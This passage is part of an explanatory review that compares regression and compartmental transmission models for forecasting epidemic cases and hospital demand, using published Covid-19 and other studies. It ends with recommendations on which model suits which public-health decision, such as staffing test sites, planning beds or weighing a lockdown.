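The statistical models were better at warning of surges, which Banholzer and colleagues defined as a rise of more than 25% in a week, so the department's rise from 100 to 130 cases was a surge but its rise from 130 to 160 was not. They measured how reliably each model gave a higher probability to weeks with a surge than to weeks without one. Prophet did best on this measure, although it was the least accurate model overall. It probably extended recent growth the most strongly, which helps to catch surges but causes large errors at peaks.

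All the forecasts used data as they stood in January 2022, so none of the models was tested with missing reports or figures that were corrected later. The six states also shared much of the same winter wave, so the 306 forecasts per horizon provide less evidence than 306 independent forecasts would.

The comparison did not include an SEIRD model. Over two weeks, an SEIRD model with a newly estimated beta would probably give forecasts similar to EpiEstim's, since both assume recent transmission will continue and immunity usually changes little in that time. The forecaster would also have to estimate how many people were exposed and infectious, and could get this wrong. The result is therefore mild evidence that an SEIRD model would not have beaten the regression.

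It is also consistent with the studies by McDonald and colleagues and by Small and Bickel, described earlier, in which simple regressions competed with the hub's more complex models.

### Studies in which transmission models did better

In *Evaluating short-term forecasting of COVID-19 cases among different epidemiological models*, Li, Bedi and colleagues (2021) found the opposite. They compared an ARIMA model with an SIR model and six growth curves in the 20 countries with the most confirmed cases in August 2020. Growth curves such as the logistic assume that total cases rise in an S shape towards a final size. ARIMA performed below average in every country. The generalised Richards curve, the most flexible of the six, was best in seven countries, and the SIR model was best only in South Africa.

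Li and colleagues tested ARIMA under unfavorable conditions. They started each country's forecasts a week after it reached 100 cases and forecast three days ahead. The first forecasts therefore used only seven days of data, which is too little to estimate an autoregressive model reliably. The growth curves and the SIR model needed less data because their equations already describe how epidemics grow.

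Li and colleagues also scored forecasts of cumulative cases. Percentage errors shrink as the total grows, so the difficult early weeks dominate the averages. The SIR model also forecast poorly in those weeks, partly because it assumed a fixed transmission rate. All the models did about equally well in the later half of the epidemic.

Models that scored well three days ahead were still unreliable over longer periods. The US had recorded about 20 million cases by the end of 2020. The growth curve had projected 13.1 million, the ARIMA model 10.0 million and the SIR model 106.1 million.

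The evidence from meningococcal disease is more favourable to transmission models, but the forecasts were of a different kind. In *Inference of transmission dynamics and retrospective forecast of invasive meningococcal disease*, Cascante-Vega, Galanti and colleagues (2023) forecast monthly US cases one to six months ahead, using data from 2006 to 2020. The disease is rare, with about one case per million people in 2019. Because far more people carry the bacterium than fall ill, the three transmission models divided the population into susceptible people, carriers and the ill. Each month, a Kalman filter adjusted the estimated size of each group using the latest case count.

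All three transmission models beat ARIMA and seasonal ARIMA at every horizon, on both the point forecast and WIS. The regressions' intervals were too wide, which WIS penalises. Cascante-Vega and colleagues gave two of the transmission models a seasonal cycle whose length they calculated from the whole series, so those models had a little information from after each forecast date. The cycle was almost exactly a year, which a forecaster would have guessed without the later data, and the third model, which had no seasonal cycle, also beat both regressions.

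This disease returns every winter without sudden waves, so knowledge of its yearly pattern stays useful for months. But the department's outbreak is new, and its cases have risen by 60% in two weeks. The monthly correction of the compartments is more relevant to the department because it serves the same purpose as the state-resetting that worked well for Covid-19 deaths.

*Identifying Key Factors in Predicting Chikungunya and Zika Transmission* (Yu, Huo and colleagues, 2026) modelled 18 outbreaks of these mosquito-borne diseases in nine regions of French Polynesia and the French West Indies. Its transmission model, which included mosquitoes, temperature and rainfall, had a similar average error to ARIMA for chikungunya and a slightly smaller one for Zika. The model clearly beat simple linear and quadratic regressions on recent weeks, so its advantage over regression depends on which regression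 it is compared with.

Yu and colleagues compared eight versions of their model on the same 18 outbreaks. The version they used for forecasting fitted best in only five, and versions with mosquitoes but without temperature fitted best in the other 13. The full version assumes that weather acts with a delay of a week, so a one-week forecast needs only past weather data, while a longer one also needs a weather forecast. They scored only point forecasts, so their results don't show whether the model's prediction intervals were reliable.

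### Forecasts made in real time

In the tests above, researchers could adjust their models after the outcome was known. Teams in the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub had to submit their forecasts before the outcome. Lopez and colleagues scored 9.7 million of these forecasts, from 24 teams, which predicted reported cases one to four weeks ahead over the 73 weeks from late July 2020.

Across all four horizons combined, seven of 22 teams beat the flat baseline for US states, and 11 beat it for the country as a whole. Forecasts were less accurate at four weeks than at one, and their intervals were less reliable. According to the abstract, most case forecasts beat the baseline, but the counts for states do not support that. Deaths were easier to forecast. Béchade and colleagues cite an evaluation of 27 models of Covid-19 deaths in which about two-thirds beat the baseline.

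Six teams beat the baseline at both levels, including the hub's ensemble, a growth-rate model from Los Alamos National Laboratory and a Columbia University transmission model that allowed for changes in behaviour. A team called LNQ scored best. It combined three machine-learning models and set their weights by hand each week, but it stopped in June 2021, before the Delta wave.

Most teams' forecast intervals were too narrow. No team's 50% intervals contained the outcome more than 36% of the time at any geographic level, and some teams' 95% intervals contained it as little as 23% of the time. In November 2020, as the winter wave began, the ensemble's 95% intervals for one week ahead contained the outcome in fewer than half of the states. The CDC stopped publishing case forecasts in December 2021. In the last set it posted, reported cases fell outside the 95% interval in most places at every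 horizon.

Results also varied with the phase of the epidemic, which Lopez and colleagues identified from the reproduction number. Most models did better at peaks and low points, and worse while cases were rising or falling. The hub's ensemble and LNQ beat the baseline in every phase. Part of the pattern reflects how hard each phase is to forecast, because Lopez and colleagues compared the scores in each phase with the baseline's average score over all phases.

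The no-change baseline could beat models even while cases were changing, because its intervals were wide. Suppose a transmission model forecasts that the department will have 240 cases a day in two weeks, with an 80% interval of 230 to 250, and the baseline forecasts 160, with an 80% interval of 110 to 210. If the actual number is 200, both miss by 40, but the transmission model's weighted interval score (WIS, where lower is better) is 35 and the baseline's is 20. A wider interval that reflected the transmission model's uncertainty would remove most of the difference.

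Lopez and colleagues could not tell whether regressions or transmission models did better, because the teams described their methods too briefly and changed them along the way. Chharia, Jeevan and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy of US CDC COVID-19 forecasting models*, sorted 51 of the hub's models into types to try to answer this question. They scored national four-week-ahead forecasts from July 2020 to January 2022 by mean absolute percentage error (MAPE), and compared them with a flat baseline and a straight line through recent weeks.

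About two-thirds of the models did worse than the flat baseline, and a third did worse than the straight line. The flat baseline's average error was 48% and the straight line's was 54%. The typical model's error rose from a little under 25% one week ahead to about 50% four weeks ahead.

The number of models that beat both baselines varied greatly between waves.

| Period | Flat baseline's error | Models that beat both baselines | Of these, compartmental | Of these, ensembles |
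|---|---|---|---|---|
| July to August 2020 | 31% | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| September 2020 to mid-February 2021 | 37% | 13 | 4 | 5 |
| Mid-February to late July 2021 | 74% | 32 | 12 | 8 |
| Late July 2021 to mid-January 2022 | 47% | 17 | 6 | 7 |

The remaining models in each row were machine-learning models, hybrids of machine-learning and compartmental models, or models of other types. The numbers are not success rates, because different numbers of each type took part in each wave. The jump to 32 in the third period happened in large part because the baseline had an error of 74%. The baseline forecast no change, but US cases fell steeply in May and June 2021, so its forecasts were far too high.

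Chharia and colleagues report average errors for compartmental and machine-learning models. These were nearly identical in the first three periods. Compartmental models averaged 31% and machine-learning models 32% in the first, 45% and 44% in the second, and both averaged 63% in the third. In the last period, which included Delta and the start of Omicron, compartmental models averaged 92% and machine-learning models 44%. The article describes these as averages for models that beat a baseline. That cannot be right for the 92%, because both baselines had errors below 50%, so the figure probably includes models that did not beat a baseline. Still, new variants plausibly worsened compartmental forecasts the most, because they changed the transmission rate and made some immune people susceptible again.

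None of the categories consisted of regressions on past cases, so these results cannot show how a short regression would have ranked. They do suggest that a careful compartmental model can compete. A team from the US Army Engineer Research and Development Center used an SEIR model with extra compartments for unreported infections and isolated people, and based its starting values on expert judgement. The model's average error over the whole period was 31%, the second lowest of all.

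Model performance has remained inconsistent since the forecasting target changed from cases to hospital admissions. In the CDC's influenza hub, the share of models that beat the baseline differed widely between the first two seasons of admissions forecasts.

### Horizon and phase

The models' relative performance changed with the forecast horizon. Béchade and colleagues ranked the models by WIS at each forecast date and rescaled the ranks so that 0 is best and 1 is worst. In the simulations, the linear regression's average rank worsened from 0.47 at 7 days to 0.57 at 14 days, and ARIMA's from 0.31 to 0.36. All the transmission models improved, though often only slightly; the SEIR model with mobility, for example, moved from 0.38 to 0.37. The vector autoregression, which forecasts hospital patients, infections and mobility together, still had the best rank at 14 days.

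The regressions fell behind partly because Béchade and colleagues used them to forecast one day ahead and then repeated the step, so small errors built up. Errors also build up in an SEIRD model whose beta is too high, but that model has fewer free parameters to get wrong. Béchade and colleagues did not test a regression with a separate equation for each horizon, like that of McDonald and colleagues, so their 14-day results are weaker evidence against regression in general than against repeated one-day regressions.

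The Euler and Rahmandad et al. studies of death forecasts, described earlier, also found that simple extrapolation did worse relative to other models as the forecast horizon lengthened.

Which model forecast better also depended on the phase of the epidemic. In the simulations, the vector autoregression had an average rank of 0.13 (lower is better) when the reproduction number was between 1.2 and 3, but 0.44 when it was between 0.5 and 0.8, where six other models did better. The SEIR model with mobility ranked best, at 0.19, when the reproduction number was below 0.5, but seven models beat it when the number was between 1.2 and 3.

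During steady growth, a regression does well because recent values contain most of the information needed for a forecast. After a peak, a regression fitted mainly to the rise needs new weights, while a transmission model already has equations for how an epidemic declines. In the simulations, growing immunity could end an epidemic, and SIR-type models include that mechanism. The waves of 2020 mostly ended because people changed their behaviour, so the transmission models' advantage may not carry over to them. In the six US states, a statistical model did particularly well while cases were falling. The Gaussian process anticipated peaks sooner than the others, probably because its forecasts drift back towards an average level instead of extending the trend.

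To choose a model by phase, the department first has to know which phase it is in. Its reproduction number is about 1.5 or about 1.1, depending on the generation interval assumed. Béchade and colleagues would class the first as high transmission and the second as stable, so the same case counts could lead the department to different models.

### Data quality and the way modellers built their models

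Béchade and colleagues also tested how much the models depended on good data. They degraded the mobility and infection data in several ways and reran the two best models that used such data. Random errors in mobility made little difference to either model. Random errors in the infection counts clearly made the vector autoregression worse but could not affect the SEIR model, which does not use them. Delays made both models worse, especially the regression.

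Less frequent mobility data made the regression worse but improved the SEIR model, up to an interval of about 20 days between data points. Béchade and colleagues suggest that slow trends in movement are enough to describe transmission and may be easier to fit. The SEIR model also assumed a 21-day delay between infection and admission, so its 14-day forecasts depend on infections that have already happened, and the forecaster's guess about future movement hardly affects them.

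Two versions of the SIRH model that tied the transmission rate to mobility had larger errors than the same models without mobility, even though mobility did drive transmission in the simulator. One had a 14-day error of 418%, compared with 50% without mobility. Part of the problem may be that these versions had no 21-day delay and so relied on a straight-line extension of recent mobility. A department that adds mobility to an SEIRD model should therefore check that it improves forecasts for past periods.

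Knowing the true recovery rates barely improved the SIRH model's forecasts. One version used the simulator's true average durations, 8 days for ordinary cases and 18 days for severe ones, and another estimated both from the data. At 14 days their errors were 50% and 54% respectively, but the version with the true durations ranked slightly worse when errors were measured in numbers of patients. This is consistent with the algebra of early growth, since a different transmission rate can make up for a wrong duration in a short forecast. The true durations were also only averages, and in Covasim the time each person spends in a stage varies in a way that the SIRH model's constant rates do not reproduce.

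The two regressions on 20 lags both predict tomorrow's hospital count from the previous 20 days, but the penalised version shrinks the weights towards zero. On real data, the penalty cut the 14-day error from 90% to 51% and gave the lowest 7-day error of any single model. On day 40 of an outbreak, the unpenalised regression has about 20 examples to estimate 21 coefficients, so it can fit the past perfectly and still forecast poorly. A penalty is more useful this early in an outbreak than it was to McDonald and colleagues, who had thousands of examples.

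The transmission models in this study were also at a disadvantage. The four basic SIRH versions started with one infectious person on the first day, kept one transmission rate throughout, and then shifted the forecast curve to meet the latest count. None of them re-estimated the number of people in each compartment. In the other studies, the transmission models that relied more on recent data did better against regressions. The meningococcal models used a Kalman filter, and the chikungunya and Zika model calculated current infections from the weekly reports.

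Data revisions probably did not cause most of the failures in real-time forecasting. Lopez and colleagues repeated their analysis without the weeks whose counts were later revised, and the results hardly changed. They then removed weeks with outliers, along with the week after each one, and got similar results again. However, removing those weeks from the scoring does not undo any harm that a bad count did to later forecasts.

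### What average ranks leave out

A model's average rank depends on how often it beat the others, not by how much. On the real hospital data at 14 days, the linear regression had an average WIS rank of 0.43 and the SIRH model with the assumed eight-day illness had one of 0.42, but their average percentage errors were 90% and 31%. The regression was usually competitive, though it occasionally made very large errors.

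Suppose the department keeps ten forecasts from each of two models. Model A is off by 10% nine times and by 400% once, and model B is off by 20% every time. Model A is more accurate in nine of the ten forecasts, but its average error is 49%, compared with 20% for model B.

An average of errors has the opposite weakness, because one very large error can raise it sharply. Chharia and colleagues report an average error of 261% for hybrid models over the whole period, largely because the average in the third wave was more than 1,400%. Yet two of the five most accurate models in the study were hybrids, and a reader who saw only the average would have ruled them out. Reporting the median error together with the worst errors would have been more informative.

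A model's average score also depends on how much of the test covers each phase of the epidemic. If a regression has a rank of 0.1 when cases are rising and 0.5 when they are falling, its average is 0.18 when four-fifths of the test dates are in rising periods and 0.42 when only a fifth are. In the simulations, half of the scored dates had a reproduction number below 0.8 and about a third had one above 1.2. Including more of the growth phase could make a different model look best.

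Forecasters working in real time also choose which weeks to submit forecasts for. In the hub comparison by Chharia and colleagues, the model with the lowest error, 5%, came from the company IQVIA and made forecasts only for a short period in which cases never changed direction. Lopez and colleagues reduced this problem by comparing models in pairs and adjusting for missing forecasts, but no adjustment can show how LNQ would have done in the Delta wave.

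## Choosing a model for a decision, or combining both

The choice of model should start from the decision the forecast will inform. Suppose the department's analysts receive four requests in the same week. Managers want to know how many staff to put on test sites next week and how many hospital beds to staff in three weeks. Ministers want advice on imposing or lifting a lockdown, and on a new pathogen with ten days of data.

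### Staffing test sites next week

A regression suits this request. Most of next week's cases will be people who are already infected, so recent counts contain most of the useful information and the department doesn't have to estimate how many people are susceptible. If it has good records of tests, it should forecast tests directly. Otherwise it can convert a case forecast into tests. If a tenth of tests are positive, 191 cases a day means 1,910 tests, which requires 32 staff who each handle 60.

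With 32 staff, however, the sites would be short-handed about half the time. Choosing a better number is a version of the newsvendor problem, named after a newspaper seller who must buy the day's copies before knowing how many will sell. *Learning When to Restart* (2025) applies it to nurse staffing and to demand for Covid-19 tests. The cost on each day is

cost = h × unused capacity + b × unmet demand

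where h is the cost of one idle unit and b the cost of one missing unit. The cheapest capacity is the forecast's quantile at the level b ÷ (h + b). One more unit saves b if demand exceeds the current capacity and wastes h if it doesn't. Adding units therefore pays until the chance of a shortage falls to h ÷ (h + b).

For nurses, the paper uses the 70% quantile, which treats being one nurse short as a little over twice as bad as having one idle. Forecast A had a median of 191 cases and an 80% interval of 150 to 240. Its 70% quantile is about 211 cases, which requires 36 staff. If turning people away is nine times as bad as having idle staff, the department needs to plan for the 90% quantile, which is 240 cases and requires 40 staff. An analyst who sends the manager only the median is in effect treating the two errors as equally bad.

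The choice would be different if the department were about to change who can get a test, or if thousands of students were returning. A regression cannot reflect such an event until its effects appear in the counts, so the analyst has to adjust the forecast by hand. Test records also understate demand if sites are already turning people away.

### Hospital beds in three weeks

Suppose 5% of reported cases enter hospital a week after the report and stay for ten days. The patients in hospital 21 days from now will be people whose cases the department reports between days 5 and 14. Because cases are reported nine days after infection, nearly half of these people are already infected. A three-week bed forecast is therefore roughly a two-week case forecast plus assumptions about severity and length of stay. For day 21, a constant growth rate gives 116 beds, a straight line 107 and the flat baseline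 80.

The best evidence for this request comes from France. In *Real-time forecasting of COVID-19-related hospital strain in France*, Massey, Boennec and colleagues (2024) evaluated the weekly forecasts of critical-care beds that their compartmental model made during 2021 for the whole country and 13 regions. Two weeks ahead, the model clearly beat the flat baseline in only 4 of the 14 areas, and a combination of ARIMA and exponential smoothing clearly beat the model in 5. Four weeks ahead, no simpler method clearly beat the model in any area, and the model beat at least one of them in 7. The advantage at four weeks is modest, because there were only 38 forecast dates and the significance tests treated them as independent. At three weeks, the department has no strong reason to prefer either kind of model, so averaging a regression and a transmission model is the better choice.

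The French model's intervals were far too narrow, because they covered uncertainty about the model's parameters but not other uncertainty about the future. This is a serious fault for bed planning, which relies on the upper end of the forecast. A penalized autoregression had the opposite strengths. It scored fairly well on the weighted interval score (WIS) but gave little warning of overload, because its forecasts mostly lagged the actual curve. Besides the WIS, a planner therefore needs to know how often beds ran short without warning.

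Useful forecasts are possible for a single hospital system. In *Optimal Hospital Capacity Management During Demand Surges* (2024), forecasts of daily Covid-19 admissions were off by 1.3 patients on average.

The department again needs a quantile to turn the forecast into a number of beds. *Evaluating infectious disease forecasts with allocation scoring rules* (Gerding, Reich and colleagues, 2023) gives the quantile's level as 1 − C ÷ L, where C is the cost of providing one unit and L is the loss from lacking one. This is a form of the newsvendor rule. If staffing a bed costs $1,000 a day and lacking one does harm equivalent to $10,000, the level is 90%. If the forecast's 90% quantile is 160 beds, the department should staff 160, although it expects to need 116.

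That assumes the 90% quantile is accurate. If actual demand exceeded it in three of the last ten forecasts, the department should raise it until past demand would have exceeded it only once. C should also include the harms of over-forecasting, such as postponed operations and officials taking the next warning less seriously.

When there aren't enough beds for every area, the department has to know where need will be greatest. Gerding and colleagues show that the best division gives every area the same forecast chance of having enough. In their example, the forecast need is four times as high in the second of two places, so the places get 2 and 8 of the 10 available units. The actual need is 1 and 10. Two people go without, but one would have gone without under any division. A forecast twice as high for both places would lead to the same division and the same loss.

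A forecast that scores well for accuracy can still lead to a poor decision. Gerding and colleagues imagined dividing 15,000 units of a resource among US states using forecasts of Covid-19 admissions for 3 January 2022. Of the ten models, the one with the second-best WIS produced the third-worst division. The best division came from a model whose forecasts were generally too low but got the states' relative needs about right. Over 13 weeks, the models' ranking by WIS was broadly similar to their ranking by how well they divided the units. Dividing the units by population did better than using any individual model, and only the forecast hub's ensemble did better still.

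A transmission model is the better choice for planning beds if a new variant is spreading or a lockdown is about to start, because either would break the recent trend. The department would also have to revise the 5% and the ten days if the variant caused milder or more severe illness.

### Imposing or lifting a lockdown

This request needs a transmission model, because a regression fitted before a lockdown cannot estimate the lockdown's effect. The model should compare the options, including doing nothing, on the outcomes that matter to the official. It should give a range of results for each option, because the assumed effect of a lockdown is uncertain. It should also show the effect of waiting. With cases growing by 3% a day, a lockdown that starts a week later starts with 23% more daily infections, and daily infections stay about that much higher throughout the decline.

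*Mathematical modelling for pandemic preparedness in Canada* describes a practical format in which the country's public health agency published a forecast of the current course beside short-term scenarios with tighter or looser measures. The scenarios should include only measures that the official can take. In *Assessing Public Health Capacity for Infectious Disease Modeling* (Crouch, Allen and colleagues, 2025), staff in US health departments said that a scenario with masks, for example, is no use where the law forbids mask rules.

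If the official has already tied the decision to a threshold, they again need a forecast. In September 2020 the Australian state of Victoria planned to ease restrictions once the 14-day average of cases fell below set levels. Moss, Tobin and colleagues (2026), in *Ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 activity to support Australia's pandemic response*, describe how their group calculated the chance of this for each date as the share of simulated paths that met the condition. For example, if 1,300 of 2,000 paths are below the threshold on 1 October, the chance is 65%. A regression that simulates whole paths can also be used to calculate this chance. The calculation does not show what will happen after restrictions are eased.

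A transmission model is also better when analysts know about a change that has not yet affected the counts. On 11 June 2022, Moss and colleagues forecast falling cases in every Australian state and territory, in line with the data. Five days later they received genomic data showing that the BA.5 variant spread faster than its predecessors. They raised transmission in their mechanistic models, and the next forecasts showed cases rising everywhere, which the reported totals did not yet show. Cases did rise later that month and peaked in July. The forecasts helped convince officials that the decline would not last.

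### A new pathogen with ten days of data

Suppose a region reports 4, 5, 5, 7, 6, 9, 8, 11, 10 and 14 cases of a new disease on ten successive days. An exponential curve fitted to these counts grows by about 13% a day and doubles every five and a half days. With only 79 cases, chance variation in the counts alone gives a 95% range for the doubling time of about 3 to 15 days. Two weeks later the region could have from 25 to 235 cases a day.

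Ten days of data are too few to estimate a regression with several lags, or the rates and starting values of an SEIRD model. The department should publish the growth rate with its range and forecast only a week or two ahead. For longer horizons, it can run scenarios in a transmission model, with durations taken from related diseases and a wide range of values for R. They can show, for example, how quickly contact tracers would have to isolate people to stop growth.

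A model that assumes the shape of the whole epidemic gives a more precise answer, but it can be badly wrong. The Cleveland Fed describes an early US model from the University of Washington that fitted a three-parameter curve to deaths. The curve assumed that the epidemic would fade as fast as it had grown, which nobody could test before the peak. The model's March 2020 forecasts were poor at longer horizons, while those from May and June matched the data well up to mid-July. A structural model from Ohio State University, which tracked contacts between people, did no better in March, and both models missed the second wave.

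The choice changes as data arrive. Case data from other places would let the department fit a pooled regression, and estimates from contact tracing could replace the borrowed durations. Once growth slows, the data also begin to show how large the wave may become. Until then, *How well did experts and laypeople forecast* advises experts to treat a broad range of outcomes as plausible and to consider telling the public so, because confident predictions that turn out wrong may reduce trust in science.

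### Forecasts that change the outcome

The newsvendor rule assumes that the decision doesn't affect demand. Gerding and colleagues therefore apply their method to hospital beds and ventilators but not to vaccines, which would reduce the number of people who fall ill. Publishing a forecast can also change the outcome. Suppose the department warns that cases will reach 369 a day in four weeks, and people respond by cutting transmission by 30%. Cases then reach only 182 a day, so the forecast was 103% too high, although the warning may have been very useful.

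Massey and colleagues point out that a forecast made just before an intervention is scored against an epidemic that the intervention has changed. This makes models look worse at peaks, when warnings and new rules are most common. They also scored forecasts of whether bed use would exceed a threshold, so that the size of an overestimate mattered less. But a forecast of an overload that officials then prevented would still count as a false alarm.

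This problem does not explain every overestimate. To check, the department can rerun the old forecast with the transmission rate that followed. If the rerun comes close to 182, the original forecast was wrong because behaviour changed, and if it still gives 300, the model has another fault. The rerun cannot show whether the forecast caused the change in behaviour. The problem barely affects one-week forecasts.

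A reassuring forecast can also prove too low if it makes people less careful. Rosenfeld and Tibshirani write that people's reactions played at most a secondary role in nearly ten years of US government forecasting exercises. They expect these reactions to remain hard to model, because there is little public data on whether people follow advice, and trust in officials is even harder to measure.

### Is regression more transparent?

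The arithmetic of a regression is easier to follow than that of an SEIRD model, and an official can work out the department's forecast of 191 by hand. But regressions used in practice are larger. The plain regression of McDonald and colleagues has 420 coefficients, which they refitted every day, so nobody can review it by reading it. An official can still check its past forecasts, but could do the same for an SEIRD model.

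An SEIRD model's assumptions are more transparent than a regression's because they concern things that other people can measure. The official can ask whether transmission will stay the same after the school holidays, and can check the assumed infectious period with a clinician. The model's estimate of how many people are immune can be compared with a survey of blood samples, and its reporting share with random testing. A regression allows none of these checks. But the official has to know to make them, and an SEIRD chart can look convincing even when its starting values are wrong.

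The two kinds of model also differ in what analysts can learn from a wrong forecast. The Cleveland Fed notes that someone who fits curves can only refit the curve or choose another. Someone with a structural model can look for the mechanism that failed, such as people's response to the outbreak or infections without symptoms. Finding that mechanism is harder, and it may help more with the next outbreak than with next week's staffing.

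Evidence from officials suggests that readable equations are only a small part of why they trust a forecast. Christen, Ombajo and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing epidemic forecast usability for policymakers*, surveyed 143 people from 46 countries and interviewed 13 people, most of whom had been involved in Covid-19 policy. Of the 25 people in high-income countries who answered the question, 76% said that knowing the modellers' earlier work gave them confidence in a forecast, and 68% named transparent assumptions. An explicit statement of uncertainty mattered to 72% of this group but to only 23% of the 13 people who answered in low-income countries. These figures are only a rough guide because the groups were small and the researchers recruited many of the participants through modelling networks.

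Forecasts had the most effect when they informed yes-or-no choices, such as whether to order more tests. An interviewee in Iceland said decision-makers would ask whether things would be "twice as bad, half as bad, or about the same". Some interviewees in lower-income countries described resistance to models from abroad, which they saw as imposed without consultation and out of touch with local data.

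Crouch and colleagues interviewed 23 people in nine US state and local health departments. Some distrusted models because pandemic forecasts had been inaccurate or inconsistent. Rural staff said their counts were too small for models to help. One state employee thought officials should not trust forecasts much yet, because Covid-19 forecasts were "still not very good". A small department may have only half a nurse's time to spare, so it needs a method that someone can run and explain in an afternoon.

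Readers also misread charts. Moss and colleagues found that some readers could mistake the edges of a shaded interval for possible paths of the epidemic, so the team drew a few simulated paths on top. They also plotted the previous week's forecast against the new data, which helped officials decide how much to trust the current forecast. *Impact of COVID-19 forecast visualizations on pandemic risk perceptions* warns that a poorly chosen chart may lead people to underestimate their own risk.

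The public can trust models more than it trusts the government that uses them. In *Public awareness of and opinions on the use of mathematical transmission modelling*, a British survey, about 65% of the larger of two groups of respondents rated the use of transmission models in policy at 7 or more out of 10 for reliability. Only 17% had high trust in government advice, and 46% said they knew too little about how the government had used models.

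### Putting one kind of model inside the other

In one type of hybrid, a learned formula sets the rates of a compartmental model. Arık and colleagues calculated each rate from a weighted sum of data such as mobility and school closures. They then converted the sum to a rate within fixed limits. For transmission from undetected infections, the formula is in effect

beta = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−sum))

A sum of −1.73 gives a beta of 0.15. If people move around less and the sum falls by 0.5, beta drops to 0.097, and R in the department's SEIRD model would fall from 1.5 to just below 1.

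The weights had sensible signs. More movement raised transmission, while school closures and bans on gatherings lowered it, with the largest effects after a few days. But governments often introduced these measures together, so the individual weights only roughly indicate each measure's effect. The model also has ten compartments, which makes it much harder to check than the department's SEIRD model.

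Arık and colleagues tested their model on deaths in US states two weeks ahead, on seven dates in May and June 2020. Its average error was 38 deaths, compared with 44 for a regression on mobility data. A simpler SEIR model with fixed rates also averaged 38, which undercuts their claim that their model is far more accurate than the alternatives. In their own tests, learned rates cut the error of a standard SEIR model by roughly half. The largest benefit came from partly replacing the model's compartments with observed values during training, a technique related to state-resetting. Without this step, the errors were 24 to 80 times as large.

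*SIMLR* (Vega, Flores and Greiner, 2021) used a short regression to forecast the weekly beta and gamma of an SIR model from their last three values. If the department's beta had been 0.17, 0.16 and 0.15 in the last three weeks, a straight line would give 0.14 next week, and weekly growth would slow from about 23% to 19%. If the government had changed its policy in the previous two to four weeks, the model forecast no change in cases, because the old trend was no longer reliable. For longer horizons, it combined the two forecasts according to the probability that policy would change.

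An official can easily understand this rule and disagree with it. The probabilities are harder to check, because there were too few policy changes to estimate them from, so the researchers set them by judgement. For example, they assumed an 80% chance of tighter restrictions when cases were rising quickly and the government had not acted for some time. Vega and colleagues acknowledge that other countries might need different values.

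Over 39 weeks from July 2020, SIMLR had a lower average percentage error than either of its two components, for the US and for six Canadian provinces. For the US it was about as accurate as LNQ, the best of 18 models from the forecast hub. Only 5 of the 19 models beat the flat forecast three to four weeks ahead. The hub's teams forecast live, while Vega and colleagues may have benefited from knowing how 2020 had gone when they set the probabilities.

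The simplest hybrid adds one term to an existing forecast. Gibson, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Outbreak Forecasts Through Model Augmentation*, lower a forecast as the predicted total of new cases builds up, imitating the loss of susceptible people:

new forecast = old forecast × exp(−theta × sum of forecasts so far)

Theta is the value that would have most improved past forecasts. With a theta of 0.0003, the department's constant-growth forecasts of 197, 242, 298 and 367 become 186, 212, 239 and 264.

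Gibson and colleagues added this term to ARIMA and two other simple methods. It cut the average error by 8% to 13% for Covid-19 admissions and by 18% to 23% for influenza. During the first Omicron wave, the improvement was about 21%. It helped little at one week and made one of the methods slightly worse. Applying it to the US hub's ensemble improved forecasts by 5% overall and by 10% before and during peaks.

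The term adds only one number, theta, for an official to understand. But theta does not measure immunity, because waves also end when people become careful, and theta would reflect that too. In a simulated epidemic, theta stayed at zero until the first wave began to slow, so the method would not have helped with the new pathogen's first ten days.

### Averaging the two

The department can instead run the models separately and combine their forecasts. Four weeks ahead, the straight line forecasts 280 cases a day, the regression 312 and the SEIRD model 347. Their median is 312 and their mean 313. If the regression's weights became unstable and it forecast 900, the median would be 347 and the mean 509, so the median is the safer choice when one model might fail badly.

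Averaging forecasts beat every individual model in Béchade and colleagues' test on real hospital data. It works because different models make different errors. If one forecast is 30 too high and the other 20 too low, their mean is 5 too high. If both are 30 too high, averaging gains nothing. A regression and an SEIRD model therefore make a better pair than two regressions, which are more likely to make the same errors.

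Moss and colleagues gave equal weight to each team's forecast. The teams used two SEIR-type models, an autoregression and a branching process, which simulates how each infection leads to others. Moss and colleagues considered giving the better models more weight but judged that the likely gain was very small and the risk of supporting a bad decision was greater. Their ensemble was the best or second-best forecast two-thirds of the time. The autoregression was the strongest single model on days with cases and typically scored about the same as the ensemble. No model did best consistently, so averaging mainly protected the government from relying on the wrong model at the wrong time.

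The ensemble still made large errors when Omicron arrived. Its forecasts were first too low, then too high, and placed the peaks about two weeks too late. Averaging can also give a less accurate forecast than the best single model. After Victoria's peak in August 2020, one SEIR-type model correctly forecast a steady decline, but the ensemble did worse because the other two models forecast too many cases.

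The way the models are combined affects the forecast interval. Suppose one model gives an 80% interval of 150 to 190 and the other gives 230 to 270. Averaging the limits gives 190 to 230, a range that is unlikely under both models. Pooling simulated paths from both, as the Australian group did, gives an interval of about 157 to 263. This interval is wider because the models disagree, which a bed planner needs to know.

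An average of forecasts has no coefficients or infectious period of its own, so an official can check it only by checking the models behind it. This is manageable with two to four models but harder in a large hub. Moss and colleagues reviewed each other's forecasts every week, so they could explain to officials which model had produced an odd feature. The department should publish the regression and SEIRD forecasts beside the average, and use the SEIRD model alone for lockdown scenarios.

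### Recommended models and checks

| Condition | Recommended model |
|---|---|
| One or two weeks ahead, with no change in rules or testing | Regression on recent counts |
| Three or four weeks ahead | Average of a regression and a transmission model with reset compartments |
| A choice between restrictions | Transmission model with several assumed effects |
| A variant or rule change not yet visible in the counts | Transmission model with a changed beta |
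| Less than about three weeks of data | Growth rate with a wide range, and scenarios for later weeks |
| Too few cases for a stable trend | Flat forecast with wide intervals, or a regression pooled with other areas |

Before relying on either kind of model, a reader should ask for:

- Past forecasts plotted against what happened, made with the data available at the time and including at least one turning point.
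- Scores against both a flat and a straight-line baseline.
- The number of times the outcome exceeded the quantile that the decision will use.
- A written statement of what the forecast assumes about behaviour, testing and policy.
- For a regression, the sum of the weights and how much they changed at the last refit.
- For an SEIRD model, the source of each duration, the share of people it implies are already immune, and the share of infections it assumes tests find.
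- The date by which new data should show whether the forecast is wrong.
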